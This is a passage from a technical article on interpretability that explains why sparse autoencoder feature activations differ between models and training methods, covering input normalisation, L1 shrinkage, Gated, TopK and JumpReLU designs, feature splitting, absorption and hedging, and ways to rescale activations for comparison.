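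Filtering out long vectors during training can leave an SAE unable to reconstruct them well. An SAE trained this way on GPT-2 did slightly better than a standard one on ordinary tokens. But when tokens with long vectors were included, its squared error was 3.5 times the total variance, far worse than always predicting the mean.

That matters for users of *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite of SAEs for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, because its developers removed extreme-norm vectors from the training data without specifying the cutoff. On Qwen3-8B-Base at layer 7, one of its SAEs had a fraction of variance unexplained of 1.02 over all tokens, again worse than predicting the mean. After Delisle and Tan removed the longest 0.8 per cent of vectors, the fraction was 0.24. Anyone using these SAEs to compare activations should apply a similar filter.

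Delisle and Tan could use the released weights of Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2 directly on raw vectors. In the first two, the error outside PC1 was typically only a few per cent higher than the total error. In Gemma Scope 2, the 2025 successor for Gemma 3, it was about twice the total error, even with special tokens excluded. The GPT-2 SAEs of Gao and colleagues need per-token normalisation first, and the same dictionary can look sound or badly distorted depending on where the error is measured. The ratio of the error outside PC1 to the total error was 1.03 in the normalised space and 10.9 in the raw one.

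### Rescaling along chosen directions

Removing PC1 is an extreme case of a broader method, which multiplies different directions by different factors. Whitening is the standard version. It centres the data, rotates it so that the principal components become the axes, and divides each axis by its standard deviation:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \text{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_j + \epsilon}}\right)\mathbf{V}^{\top}(\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

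The columns of $\mathbf{V}$ are the principal components, and $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$th. Whitening is reversible, but it equalises the variance along every direction and does not preserve the angles between vectors. It also makes training weight errors equally in every direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening reduced the error outside PC1 by 39.4 per cent, about as much as removing PC1 did, but total error rose to 2.4 times the standard value.

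Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, take the scaling factors from the model's weights rather than the data. A language model's last step, the readout, is a matrix that turns the final vector into logits, one score for each possible output. This matrix amplifies some directions more than others. If its gains in two directions are 100 and 1, an error in the first direction adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the logits as an equal error in the second. Xiao and Wilson compare SAEs trained on the logits with SAEs trained on the same information after removing the gains. Either set of inputs can be converted exactly into the other, so any difference in the learned features must come from the scaling and its effect on training.

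In a synthetic test, each data point was a mixture of two of 16 known directions in an eight-dimensional space. Xiao and Wilson measured recovery by the average cosine between the true directions and their best-matching learned ones. Removing the gains improved recovery from 0.50 to 0.84 when they generated the data before applying gains of up to 100, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 when they generated the same structure directly in the output space. In both cases, recovery was better when the inputs were in the space where the structure was sparse.

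Nobody knows that space for a real language model. On three such models, Xiao and Wilson found that SAEs generally did better at the task their scaling emphasised. Removing the gains gave better reconstruction of the unscaled vectors in all 18 settings, while training on logits gave better reconstruction of the logits in 17. Incomplete training can also account for part of such a gap. In a smaller comparison with only a few output labels, longer training reduced the gap from 0.0198 to 0.0016.

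Feature activations from these schemes need an extra step before they can be compared. With a unit-length decoder, an activation equals the length of the feature's contribution only in the rescaled space. Mapping the decoder direction back to the original space changes its length by a different factor for each feature, so two activations of 5 can represent contributions of very different sizes.

### Whether to keep the norm

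The argument for discarding token norms is that the model makes little use of them. RMSNorm removes each vector's length before each step, and swapping norms barely changes the predictions. An encoder that measures length also uses some of its features to represent it. Discarding norms removes a common problem in comparisons between models too, since fine-tuning can make vectors longer without changing their direction.

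But RMSNorm acts on a copy, so the vector in the residual stream keeps its length, and each later layer adds its output to that vector. Adding an output of length 5 can considerably change the direction of a vector of length 5 but will hardly change the direction of one of length 100, so the norm affects how easily later layers can overwrite what is there. The norm-swapping test suggests that this effect was small at the layer Naihin and Stambler studied, though it could be larger at other layers. Massive activations also have a function, and removing the weights that produce them can severely damage a model. The cosine-scored SAEs kept a little of the norm even though training allowed them to discard it, and the sentiment result suggests that some concepts depend on it.

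The choice of normalisation depends partly on the comparison. Per-token normalisation is better for testing whether two models represent a concept in similar proportion to everything else at a token. Measuring how much a feature adds to the residual stream also requires the token's norm. Storing each token's norm with its feature activations allows both comparisons, because multiplying a per-token normalised activation by the norm gives the feature's contribution in raw units, provided the decoder vector has unit length.

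## How sparsity penalties shrink activations

Two SAEs with identically scaled inputs and decoder directions of length 1 can still have activations of different sizes if one of them was trained with an L1 penalty. The penalty increases with activation size, so training settles on values that are too small. This effect, called shrinkage, can't be fully undone with a multiplier.

### The loss for a single feature

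Take an activation vector that consists of one feature's decoder direction, of length 1, multiplied by an amount $a$. The SAE gives the feature an activation $f$, so the squared reconstruction error is $(a - f)^2$ and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = (a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

Its slope, $-2(a - f) + \lambda$, is zero at $f = a - \lambda/2$. When $a$ is below $\lambda/2$ that value would be negative, which an SAE doesn't allow, so the best choice is zero:

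$$f = \max\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\right)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a true activation of 1 comes out as 0.5, an example from Rajamanoharan and colleagues' paper on Gated SAEs. The error curve is nearly flat around $f = a$, so lowering $f$ slightly adds almost no reconstruction error but reduces the penalty by $\lambda$ per unit. An encoder can produce the shrunken values exactly by lowering the feature's bias by $\lambda/2$. If the decoder norm is not fixed and the penalty acts on $f\|\mathbf{d}\|$, the same result holds for the length of the contribution. Statisticians have known about this effect since the 1990s from the lasso, a form of regression with the same penalty.

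The subtraction is the same for strong and weak activations, so weak ones lose a larger share of their size. With $\lambda = 1$, an activation of 10 loses 5 per cent, an activation of 1 loses half, and an activation of 0.4 becomes zero. The subtraction also changes the ratio between a feature's activations on two tokens, which rescaling the feature cannot correct. True activations of 4 and 1 become 3.5 and 0.5, so the ratio rises from 4 to 7. The multiplier that restores the 3.5 to 4 raises the 0.5 only to 0.57.

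Adding $\lambda/2$ back would repair the non-zero values in this example, but real tokens have many active features whose directions overlap. If two features are active and their decoder directions have cosine $\rho$, the loss is lowest when each activation falls short by

$$\frac{\lambda}{2(1 + \rho)}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, each activation shrinks by 0.33 if the cosine between the two directions is 0.5, and by 1 if it is $-0.5$. Lowering both activations increases the reconstruction error more when the directions point the same way, so training lowers them less. How much a feature's activation shrinks at a token therefore depends on which other features are active there, so no fixed correction is exact.

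### The penalty and the scale of the inputs

Multiplying all the inputs by $s$ turns the true activation into $sa$, and the SAE reports $sa - \lambda/2$. Dividing by $s$ to return to the original units gives

$$\frac{f}{s} = a - \frac{\lambda}{2s}$$

which is what a penalty of $\lambda/s$ would have produced on the original inputs. A fixed $\lambda$ therefore matters less when the vectors are long.

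With $\lambda = 1$, the SAE outputs 3.5 for a feature whose true activation is 4. In a model whose activations are ten times smaller, the same feature has a true activation of 0.4, which is below the cutoff of 0.5, so the SAE outputs 0. Someone comparing the two SAEs would wrongly conclude that the second model doesn't represent the concept. Multiplying the second SAE's activations by 10 doesn't help, because the feature's activation is still 0. If the second SAE had used $\lambda = 0.1$, it would have output 0.35, a tenth of 3.5. This is one reason to normalise inputs before training. Lieberum and colleagues did so partly to make one value of $\lambda$ transfer between layers and sites.

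SAEs that are described similarly often have different values of $\lambda$. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, the coefficient for L1 SAEs rises over the first third of training, and an automatic tuner then adjusts it to reach a target L0. Two SAEs trained this way can have the same L0 but different final values of $\lambda$, and so different amounts of shrinkage. To judge whether their activations are comparable, one needs the final $\lambda$ and the scale of the training inputs as well as L0.

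### Measuring shrinkage

An imperfect reconstruction is normally shorter than its input even when no penalty has acted on it, so comparing their lengths is not enough to detect shrinkage. For example, if an SAE with no overall bias explains 80 per cent of the variance in inputs centred on zero, the root mean square length of its reconstructions is $\sqrt{0.8}$ times that of the inputs, or about 89 per cent.

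Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what single factor would best correct the reconstructions. Their relative reconstruction bias is

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{x}]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. Dividing the reconstructions by $\gamma$ minimises their squared error, so 1 means no bias and values below 1 mean shrinkage. If the feature above always had a true activation of 4 and a reading of 3.5, $\gamma$ would be 0.875. In SAEs trained on a one-layer language model, $\gamma$ was below 1 with an L1 penalty and fell further as $\lambda$ rose, while Gated SAEs stayed near 1. The results on Pythia-2.8B, a larger model, were similar. Since $\gamma$ is one number for the whole SAE, and long vectors dominate it, it can't identify which features have shrunk.

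Gao and colleagues (2024) tested for shrinkage more directly, using individual activations. They ran the encoder to find which features were active at each token, then held that set and the decoder fixed while searching for the non-negative activations that gave the lowest reconstruction error. If training has left activations too small, this refinement should raise them. Activations tended to rise in the ReLU SAEs, which were trained with an L1 penalty. In the TopK SAEs they didn't rise on average, and the adjustments were smaller. Refinement improved the reconstructions of both kinds but closed only part of the gap between them, so shrinkage was not the only problem with the ReLU SAEs.

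A July 2026 audit, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), repeated the test in a setting where the right answer is known. Bal trained a toy network to compress 32 synthetic concepts into 8 dimensions, and it kept 22 of the concepts. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 features on the network's activation vectors and refined two SAEs with about four active features per token, using 5,000 vectors not used to train either one.

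| SAE | L0 | Fall in squared error after refinement | Average change in active features' size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 4.23 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK, $k = 4$ | 4.00 | 64.8% | −0.05% |

The L1 activations rose by nearly a quarter, which is clear evidence of shrinkage, while the TopK activations didn't change on average. The size of the effect probably won't carry over to language models, because this was one author's test on a very small network, and four features can fit an eight-dimensional vector closely once their sizes are free to change. The reductions in error also don't fit well with the earlier finding that refinement closes only part of the gap. Before refinement, the average squared error at this sparsity was 0.0143 for L1 and 0.0106 for TopK. Applying the table's percentages to those averages gives about 0.0013 for L1 and 0.0037 for TopK, which would put L1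 ahead. This calculation is rough because the averages cover three training runs, but it suggests that shrinkage explains more of the L1 SAE's error in the toy network than in GPT-2.

The TopK error fell by almost two-thirds while the average activation stayed the same, so many individual activations must have been wrong, some too high and others too low. One likely cause is a limit on the encoder. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that one layer of weights followed by a simple nonlinearity can't recover every sparse combination exactly when there are more concepts than dimensions and at least two can be present at once. Suppose a feature's encoder and decoder directions are the same, and a neighbouring feature's direction has a cosine of 0.5 with them. When the neighbour contributes 4, it adds 2 to the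 first feature's pre-activation, whether or not the first feature's concept is present. The encoder direction can tilt away from one such neighbour but not from thousands. So even an SAE without shrinkage, whose activations are right on average, can get a particular feature's activation wrong at a particular token.

### What each remedy does to activation size

The table shows the values that minimise the loss for several training methods in the one-feature example, with $\lambda = 1$ wherever there is a penalty. A trained SAE only approximates these values.

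| True activation | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| L1, then the best single multiplier (1.18) | 0 | 0.12 | 1.76 | 4.12 |
| L1, then a learned scale and shift | 0 | 0.6 | 2 | 4 |
| Gated | 0 | 0.6 | 2 | 4 |
| JumpReLU with an L0 penalty | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The earliest remedy was to correct the SAE after training. Wright and Sharkey, whom Rajamanoharan and colleagues credit with drawing attention to shrinkage in SAEs in 2024, proposed fine-tuning a scale factor for each feature. As the second row shows, scaling alone makes strong activations too large and leaves weak ones too small. A shift fixes that in the simple example, but activations that the penalty pushed to zero stay at zero. Fine-tuning the whole SAE without the penalty doesn't work either, because the SAE loses its sparsity or its features become harder to interpret.

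Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested such a correction by freezing the encoder and decoder directions of an L1 SAE and learning a new scale and shift for each feature. This removed the shrinkage but brought only a small part of the improvement that Gated SAEs achieved. L1 training had evidently also produced worse directions, so after the correction a feature's activations are about the right size but may still measure a slightly wrong feature. Bal found a similar difference at an L0 of about 4, where the TopK SAEs had a decoder direction close to every one of the 22 concepts in every run, while the L1 SAEs had one for 77 per cent of them on average.

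Gated SAEs keep the L1 penalty but confine it to detection. One part of the encoder, the gate, decides whether a feature is active, and another estimates its size. The two share an encoder direction but have separate scales and biases:

$$f_i = \mathbb{1}[\pi^{\text{gate}}_i > 0]\cdot \text{ReLU}(\pi^{\text{mag}}_i)$$

The first factor is 1 when the gate's pre-activation is positive and 0 otherwise. Because this step provides no gradient for training, the loss includes an extra term that trains the gate's positive pre-activations to reconstruct the vector through a frozen copy of the decoder. Performance fell when this term could change the decoder. The L1 penalty applies to the same pre-activations. In the one-feature example they settle at $a - \lambda/2$, as in an ordinary L1 SAE, so the gate opens when $a$ exceeds 0.5. The reported size comes from the other path, which has no penalty,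 so a Gated SAE gives 0.6 for a true activation of 0.6, where an L1 SAE gives 0.1. By 2026 Gated SAEs had become a common baseline, according to *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

TopK and BatchTopK don't penalise activation size, so training adjusts the surviving activations only to improve the reconstruction. However, an SAE described as TopK may still have a size penalty added. Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to a TopK SAE on GPT-2 to test whether the lack of a penalty explained why important features differed between training runs. With unit decoders, a feature only partly aligned with the dominant direction, PC1, needs a larger activation to contribute the same amount along PC1, so the penalty favours a feature that points straight along it. Decoder directions did become more similar between runs, even in their components outside PC1, but the penalty also shrinks activations,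 for the reason given in the arithmetic above. A researcher who wants the same features in every run may therefore have to accept some bias in activation sizes.

A JumpReLU SAE with an L0 penalty adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each active feature, whatever its size. In the one-feature example, keeping the feature adds $\lambda$ and dropping it adds $a^2$ in reconstruction error, so the best threshold is $\sqrt{\lambda}$, and activations above it keep their full size. The penalty can influence only the thresholds, and the other weights are trained only to reconstruct. Input scale still affects whether a feature is detected. Multiplying the inputs by $s$ at fixed $\lambda$ is equivalent to using a penalty of $\lambda/s^2$, so with $\lambda = 1$ the smaller model's activation of 0.4 is set to 0 here too. Some JumpReLU SAEs do penalise size, including those trained with Anthropic's January 2025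 recipe, whose penalty levels off as activations grow and so mostly affects weak ones.

Other methods soften the L1 penalty. *Aligned Training* (2026) combines its own method with p-annealing, which replaces the penalty on $f$ with one on $f^p$ and lowers $p$ below 1 during training, so larger activations shrink less. With $p = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, a true activation of 4 shrinks to about 3.87, compared with 3.5 under L1. The SAE in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each feature its own penalty weight, which is lower for features with larger typical activations. It sets the weights relative to the currently active features, so their pattern is the same whether activations run up to 1 or up to 100. A minimum weight, for example 0.1, leaves a little shrinkage even in the strongest features, but features with weak typical activations shrink more.

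### Bias at the cutoff

Every method in the table sets some weak activations to zero, which biases the mean over active tokens even when the remaining values are correct. If a feature's true activations on three tokens are 0.6, 2 and 4, the Gated SAE keeps all three, for a mean of 2.2, while the JumpReLU SAE keeps only the 2 and the 4, for a mean of 3. The feature therefore appears stronger in the JumpReLU SAE, although the two SAEs agree on every token where both are active.

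Encoder errors also bias activations just above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, the true activation is 0.9, and overlap with other features shifts the pre-activation up or down by 0.3. The SAE outputs 1.2 when the shift is upward and zero when it is downward. The values that pass the threshold are therefore too high on average, by an amount that depends on the threshold.

A JumpReLU SAE learns each threshold from the tokens whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around it, so the threshold's position depends on details of training. Lieberum and colleagues report that a wide window gives biased estimates and SAEs that are sparse but reconstruct less well, while a very narrow one is too noisy for the thresholds to train at all. They used a window of 0.001 for inputs with a mean squared norm of 1, and it would need to change with the input scale.

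In a TopK SAE, the cutoff varies from token to token. The French feature might be kept with an activation of 2 in a plain sentence but set to zero, with the same pre-activation, in a sentence where $k$ other features are stronger. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* replaces the ranking after training with a fixed threshold, which is the average, over many batches, of the smallest activation kept in each. This threshold zeroes some activations that training would have kept and keeps some that it would have zeroed.

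A threshold shared by all features can be too high for some and too low for others, as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found for BatchTopK. Its BatchTopK thresholds were much higher than its JumpReLU thresholds. As L0 rose, the BatchTopK thresholds fell while the JumpReLU thresholds rose. Two SAEs with equal L0 can therefore cut off the same feature at quite different activation values.

Bal's audit includes more extreme cases. In the TopK SAE with $k = 4$, all 22 concepts had a feature with a closely matching decoder direction, but two of those features never fired when their concept was present. Bal traces failures of this kind to pairs of concepts that the network stores in opposite directions, which an encoder with only non-negative outputs can't always tell apart. Three of the 18 matched features in a weaker SAE with $k = 13$ never fired, which Bal attributes to competition for the $k$ places.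 One pre-activation in that SAE was so close to the cutoff that rounding differences between runs determined whether the feature was active.

### Which pairs a multiplier can reconcile

Simple rescaling works best when neither SAE penalises the size of its reported activations. TopK, BatchTopK, Gated, and JumpReLU with an L0 penalty all qualify, in any combination. Both SAEs should read the same layer and have unit-norm decoders, or have their decoder norms folded into the activations. The comparison should cover only tokens where both features are active and comfortably above both cutoffs. Reconstruction quality should also be similar. With centred inputs and no shrinkage in either SAE, one that explains 90 per cent of the variance produces reconstructions about 13 per cent longer than one that explains 70 per cent. The poorer SAE's reconstructions may be shorter partly because it lacks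 some features and partly because some of its activations are too low.

Rescaling can also make two L1 SAEs agree if $\lambda$ was set in proportion to the scale of their inputs. If one SAE's inputs are $s$ times larger, its activation is $s(a - \lambda/2)$ where the other's is $a - \lambda/2$, so dividing by $s$ makes them match. Both activations are still too small, but by the same amount, at least where the two dictionaries have similar features active. If $\lambda$ wasn't proportional to input scale, the penalties subtract different amounts relative to that scale, and no single multiplier matches both weak and strong activations.

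A single scale factor cannot convert activations between an L1 SAE and an SAE without a size penalty, because the correct factor depends on the size of the activation. At $\lambda = 1$, it is 1.14 for a true activation of 4 and 6 for a true activation of 0.6. One can instead refine the activations of both SAEs first, with the active sets and decoders held fixed, and then rescale. This requires an optimisation at every token and corrects only the sizes of the activations. A feature that is zero in one SAE and 2 in the other will still be zero in the first, and refinement does not repair directions that L1 training distorted.

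## How sparsity level and dictionary size divide activation among features

Two SAEs can give the same concept different activations even if they take the same vectors as input, have unit-length decoders and show no shrinkage, because they divide the concept differently among their features. This division depends largely on L0 and dictionary width (the number of features).

This invented example is based on one in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026). Suppose a model represents "pet", "dog" and "cat" along three perpendicular directions. The word "pet" has the vector $(4, 0, 0)$, "dog" has $(4, 3, 0)$ and "cat" has $(4, 0, 3)$, so the pet concept has a strength of 4 in all three. Each word makes up 10 per cent of the tokens, and the rest of the text is unrelated to animals. The table shows the feature that someone looking for the pet concept might pick in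 each of four SAEs.

| SAE and feature | "pet" | "dog" | "cat" | Tokens active | Mean when active | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features: pet | 4 | 4 | 4 | 30% | 4 | 4 |
| Splitting: dog | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10% | 5 | 5 |
| Absorption: pet | 4 | 0 | 4 | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| Hedging: pet | 3.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 30% | 4.2 | 4.5 |

No multiplier turns one row into another. The absorption row has the same maximum and the same mean when active as the first row, so neither statistic distinguishes them. Its mean over all tokens is 0.8 instead of 1.2, but multiplying by 1.5 to correct this raises "pet" and "cat" to 6, which is too high.

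### Splitting

In the SAE with splitting, each of the three words has its own feature. The dog feature's decoder direction is $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$, so an activation of 5 reconstructs "dog" exactly. Separate pet and dog features would need activations of 4 and 3. Splitting reduces the number of active features from two to one and the sum of activations from 7 to 5. Both a limit on L0 and an L1 penalty therefore encourage it.

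Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on GPT-2. The smallest had a single weekday feature, while one with 49,152 features had a separate feature for each day. The weekday direction seemed close to the mean of the single-day directions. If the days are equally common, a Monday feature fires about a seventh as often as the weekday feature, although both SAEs were trained on the same model.

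Splitting can be harmless if all the resulting features are easy to find. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a Gemma Scope SAE with separate features for words starting with a lower-case "l" and a capital "L". The two features together identified words starting with that letter much better than either did alone.

### Absorption

In absorption, the general feature remains but stops firing on some tokens it should cover. In the example, the pet feature's encoder direction could be $(1, -4/3, 0)$, which gives 4 on "pet" and "cat" but $4 - 4 = 0$ on "dog". The dog feature, again with decoder direction $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$, supplies the missing pet component. The pet feature's decoder direction is still $(1, 0, 0)$, so comparing decoder directions would not reveal that the feature fails to fire on "dog".

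Chanin and colleagues prove that a sparsity penalty encourages absorption when a specific concept never occurs without a general one. In their toy model, the general concept is present in 25 per cent of inputs and the specific one in 5 per cent. By their formula, the expected L1 penalty is $0.30\lambda$ for separate features and $0.25\lambda$ for full absorption, with perfect reconstruction in both cases. The lower figure assumes that the specific feature's decoder has length 1.41. If the length is held at 1, the penalty for full absorption rises to about $0.27\lambda$, which makes the incentive weaker but doesn't remove it. Absorption also occurs in TopK SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty.

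The general feature may also go only partly silent. When the strength of the general concept varied in the toy model, its feature had these activations:

| General concept | Specific concept | General feature | Specific feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

When the general concept falls by 10 per cent, from 1.00 to 0.90, its feature's activation falls by 45 per cent. If a second model represented the concept slightly more weakly, comparing this feature's activations would greatly exaggerate the difference.

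The clearest case in a real model is a "starts with S" feature in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59. This feature does not activate on "short", which has its own feature. The "short" feature's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled activation vectors) uses to detect an initial S. This is about a fifth of the "starts with S" feature's cosine, but the "short" feature's activation is about five times as large, presumably compared with the "starts with S" feature's on other S words. The two features therefore contribute similar amounts along the probe direction. Removing the "short" feature damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other feature did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the feature's component along the probe direction, removing the rest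 of it had no significant effect.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, and more of it at lower L0 and greater width. Its count is conservative because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several features share the missing component.

A larger dictionary doesn't always make the problem worse. Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. For each prefix, the table shows the share of inputs that activated the best feature for an initial "a".

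| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle width, features for "ab", "ap" and "as" included part of the "a" direction. At the largest width, the general and specific features coexisted. However, the largest SAE also had a $k$ of 128, compared with 32 for the two smaller ones. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the larger $k$, so the low $k$ may have been the main cause. About 70 per cent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in every wider one, so changing the width leaves many features largely unchanged. It is not yet known whether the same holds inside a language model, where most SAEs are trained.

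### Hedging

A narrow dictionary may have only one feature for all three pet words. If its direction is $(1, 0, 0)$, the average squared error over the three words is 6. Changing the direction to about $(0.94, 0.24, 0.24)$ lowers the error to 3.9, so training mixes some of "dog" and "cat" into the pet feature. The feature then activates more strongly on "dog" than on "pet", although the pet concept is equally strong in both, and the reconstruction of "dog" includes a "cat" component of about 1.1.

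*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging and traces it to the reconstruction error, so removing the sparsity penalty doesn't prevent it. With one feature and two concepts, they found that the feature included a positive component of the second concept when that concept occurred only alongside the first, and a negative component when the two tended not to occur together. When the concepts were independent, the feature was correct, but the decoder bias included the second concept.

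One experiment measured hedging in Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 features to a trained SAE and continuing to train it, alongside a copy with no added features. If the old features had been hedging, their decoder directions should lose the components that the new features now represent. They did, by more than chance would explain, at every width from 128 to 65,536, and the shift was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below. In a separate test, one feature added to an SAE with 8,192 features came to respond to stylesheets in web pages. The old feature that changed most along the new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link stylesheets and other files.

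Hedging adds components of specific concepts to a general feature's encoder, while absorption subtracts them. Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside a larger one, reduce absorption but increase hedging because each small dictionary has to reconstruct the input by itself. *Feature Hedging* reports that giving the inner dictionaries less weight made the two effects nearly cancel out in a toy model and improved several benchmark scores in Gemma, but one weighting can't always balance the effects for every feature. Part of any difference between a matryoshka SAE and a standard one may therefore come from this trade-off.

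### How a wrong L0 changes the directions

Even a dictionary with enough features can mix concepts if too few features can be active at once. For example, an SAE that can use only one feature per token might have to represent two perpendicular concepts, each with a strength of 1 when present. The first concept occurs alone as often as it occurs with the second. A feature pointing along the first concept leaves no error when that concept is alone and a squared error of 1 when both are present. Tilting the feature to $(0.85, 0.53)$ reduces the total squared error for the two cases from 1 to 0.38. The feature's activation is then 0.85 when the first concept is alone and 1.38 when both are present, though the first concept is equally strong in both cases.

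*Sparse but Wrong* proves that such an incentive exists when L0 is too low, and tests the effect on synthetic data with known concepts. The main test used 50 perpendicular concepts in a 100-dimensional space, with random correlations between them and an average of 11 present per input. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the concepts correctly. With an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture of concepts. With an L0 of 18, many features were correct but others were not. In a smaller test with a true L0 of 2, lowering the SAE's L0 to 1.8 was enough to cause mixing, even though training started from the correct solution.

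The mixed features reconstruct better than the correct ones. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. Choosing the SAE with the higher FVE at a fixed, low L0 can therefore mean choosing worse features.

Equal L0 doesn't guarantee comparable features. An SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training never fully recovered from mixing features early on, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 did. The best L0 also depends on width. It was about 7.6 for an SAE with 25 features on the same data, which is too low for one with 50.

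Nobody knows the true L0 for a language model. *Sparse but Wrong* proposes estimating it indirectly from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, which should rise when features share components of the same concepts. In SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this average rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Accuracy at detecting labelled concepts with a few features also peaked at an L0 near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which the paper takes as evidence that most are too sparse.

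That conclusion is less certain than the synthetic results. The tests covered only a few layers. The Gemma curve was also nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so the measure is better at ruling out very low values than at finding the best one. In the Gemma Scope SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested, first-letter features were most accurate at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. The best L0 may therefore differ between concepts.

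### Comparing groups of features

When a concept is spread over several features, their contributions have to be added as vectors. For example, on "dog", one SAE's separate pet and dog features contribute vectors of lengths 4 and 3, while another SAE's split dog feature contributes a vector of length 5. The lengths sum to 7 in the first SAE and 5 in the second, but the total contribution is the same vector in both: $4(1,0,0) + 3(0,1,0) = 5(0.8,0.6,0) = (4,3,0)$.

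To isolate the pet concept, project the sum onto a fixed direction $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1:

$$P = \sum_{i \in G} f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{u})$$

Here $G$ is the group of features, and $\mathbf{u}$ could come from a linear probe trained on the model's activation vectors. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ must be the same for both SAEs. With $\mathbf{u} = (1,0,0)$, $P$ on "dog" is 4 with separate features and also 4 ($5 \times 0.8$) with splitting or absorption. With hedging, $P$ is about 4.2 on "dog" and 3.5 on "pet", because the reconstruction itself is wrong.

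$P$ depends on which features are in the group. Chanin and colleagues find split features by training a classifier on the best $k$ features and checking whether adding another raises its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. This finds pairs such as "l" and "L" but can miss features that each matter for only a few tokens, such as the one for "short". They test for absorption by looking for tokens on which every feature in such a group is inactive. Including all active features avoids these omissions, but then $P$ plus the decoder bias's projection equals the projection of the whole reconstruction, $\hat{\mathbf{x}} \cdot \mathbf{u}$. An SAE is useful for showing which features carry a concept, but $\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{u}$ is enough to measure how strongly the concept is present, and computing it doesn't require an SAE.

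Bussmann and Leask provide some evidence that groups are interchangeable. They replaced features in a small SAE with the corresponding group from a larger one, matching features by a decoder cosine similarity above 0.7. Most replacements lowered L0 and raised the reconstruction error, though not by much. Adding the similar features without removing the originals was worse. When 879 such features from a 1,536-feature SAE were added one at a time to a 768-feature SAE, 598 increased the error, because the smaller SAE already represented much of the same information. Each group should therefore contain features from only one SAE.

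The "short" case supports projecting onto a fixed direction, but it is one token in one SAE. None of these studies compared $P$ for the same tokens across two SAEs of different width or L0, so using $P$ for such comparisons is still a proposal. Comparing each SAE's $P$ with $\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{u}$, after allowing for the decoder bias, would show how much of the concept the chosen group misses.

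## Putting a feature on a standard scale

Two features from different SAEs can respond to the same tokens with activations of different sizes. When neither shrinkage nor splitting explains the gap, it is mostly a difference of unit, which rescaling can remove. Some rescaling methods need only the SAE's weights, while others need statistics from a reference corpus, a fixed body of text. The methods correct for different things, so they can rank the same two activations differently.

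### One token on nine scales

A and B are JumpReLU SAEs trained on the same layer of one language model, and each has a feature for French. The table gives invented values for each feature on one French word and on a reference corpus.

| | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation on the word, $f$ | 12 | 5 |
| Decoder norm, $\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert$ | 1 | 3 |
| JumpReLU threshold, $\theta$ | 2 | 1 |
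| Firing rate, $p$ | 1% | 2% |
| Median when firing | 5 | 2 |
| Mean when firing, $m$ | 6 | 2.5 |
| Standard deviation when firing, $s$ | 4 | 1.5 |
| Maximum on the corpus, $M$ | 40 | 15 |
| Contribution lengths of all features on the word, added up | 150 | 250 |

Above the threshold, both features' activations follow an exponential distribution, with many weak activations and few strong ones. The next table shows the activations of 12 and 5 on each scale. $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all tokens, including those where the feature is zero.

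| Scale | Formula | Data needed | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | $f$ | none | 12 | 5 |
| Length of contribution | $f\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert$ | weights | 12 | 15 |
| Multiple of threshold | $f/\theta$ | weights | 6 | 5 |
| Fraction of maximum | $f/M$ | corpus | 0.30 | 0.33 |
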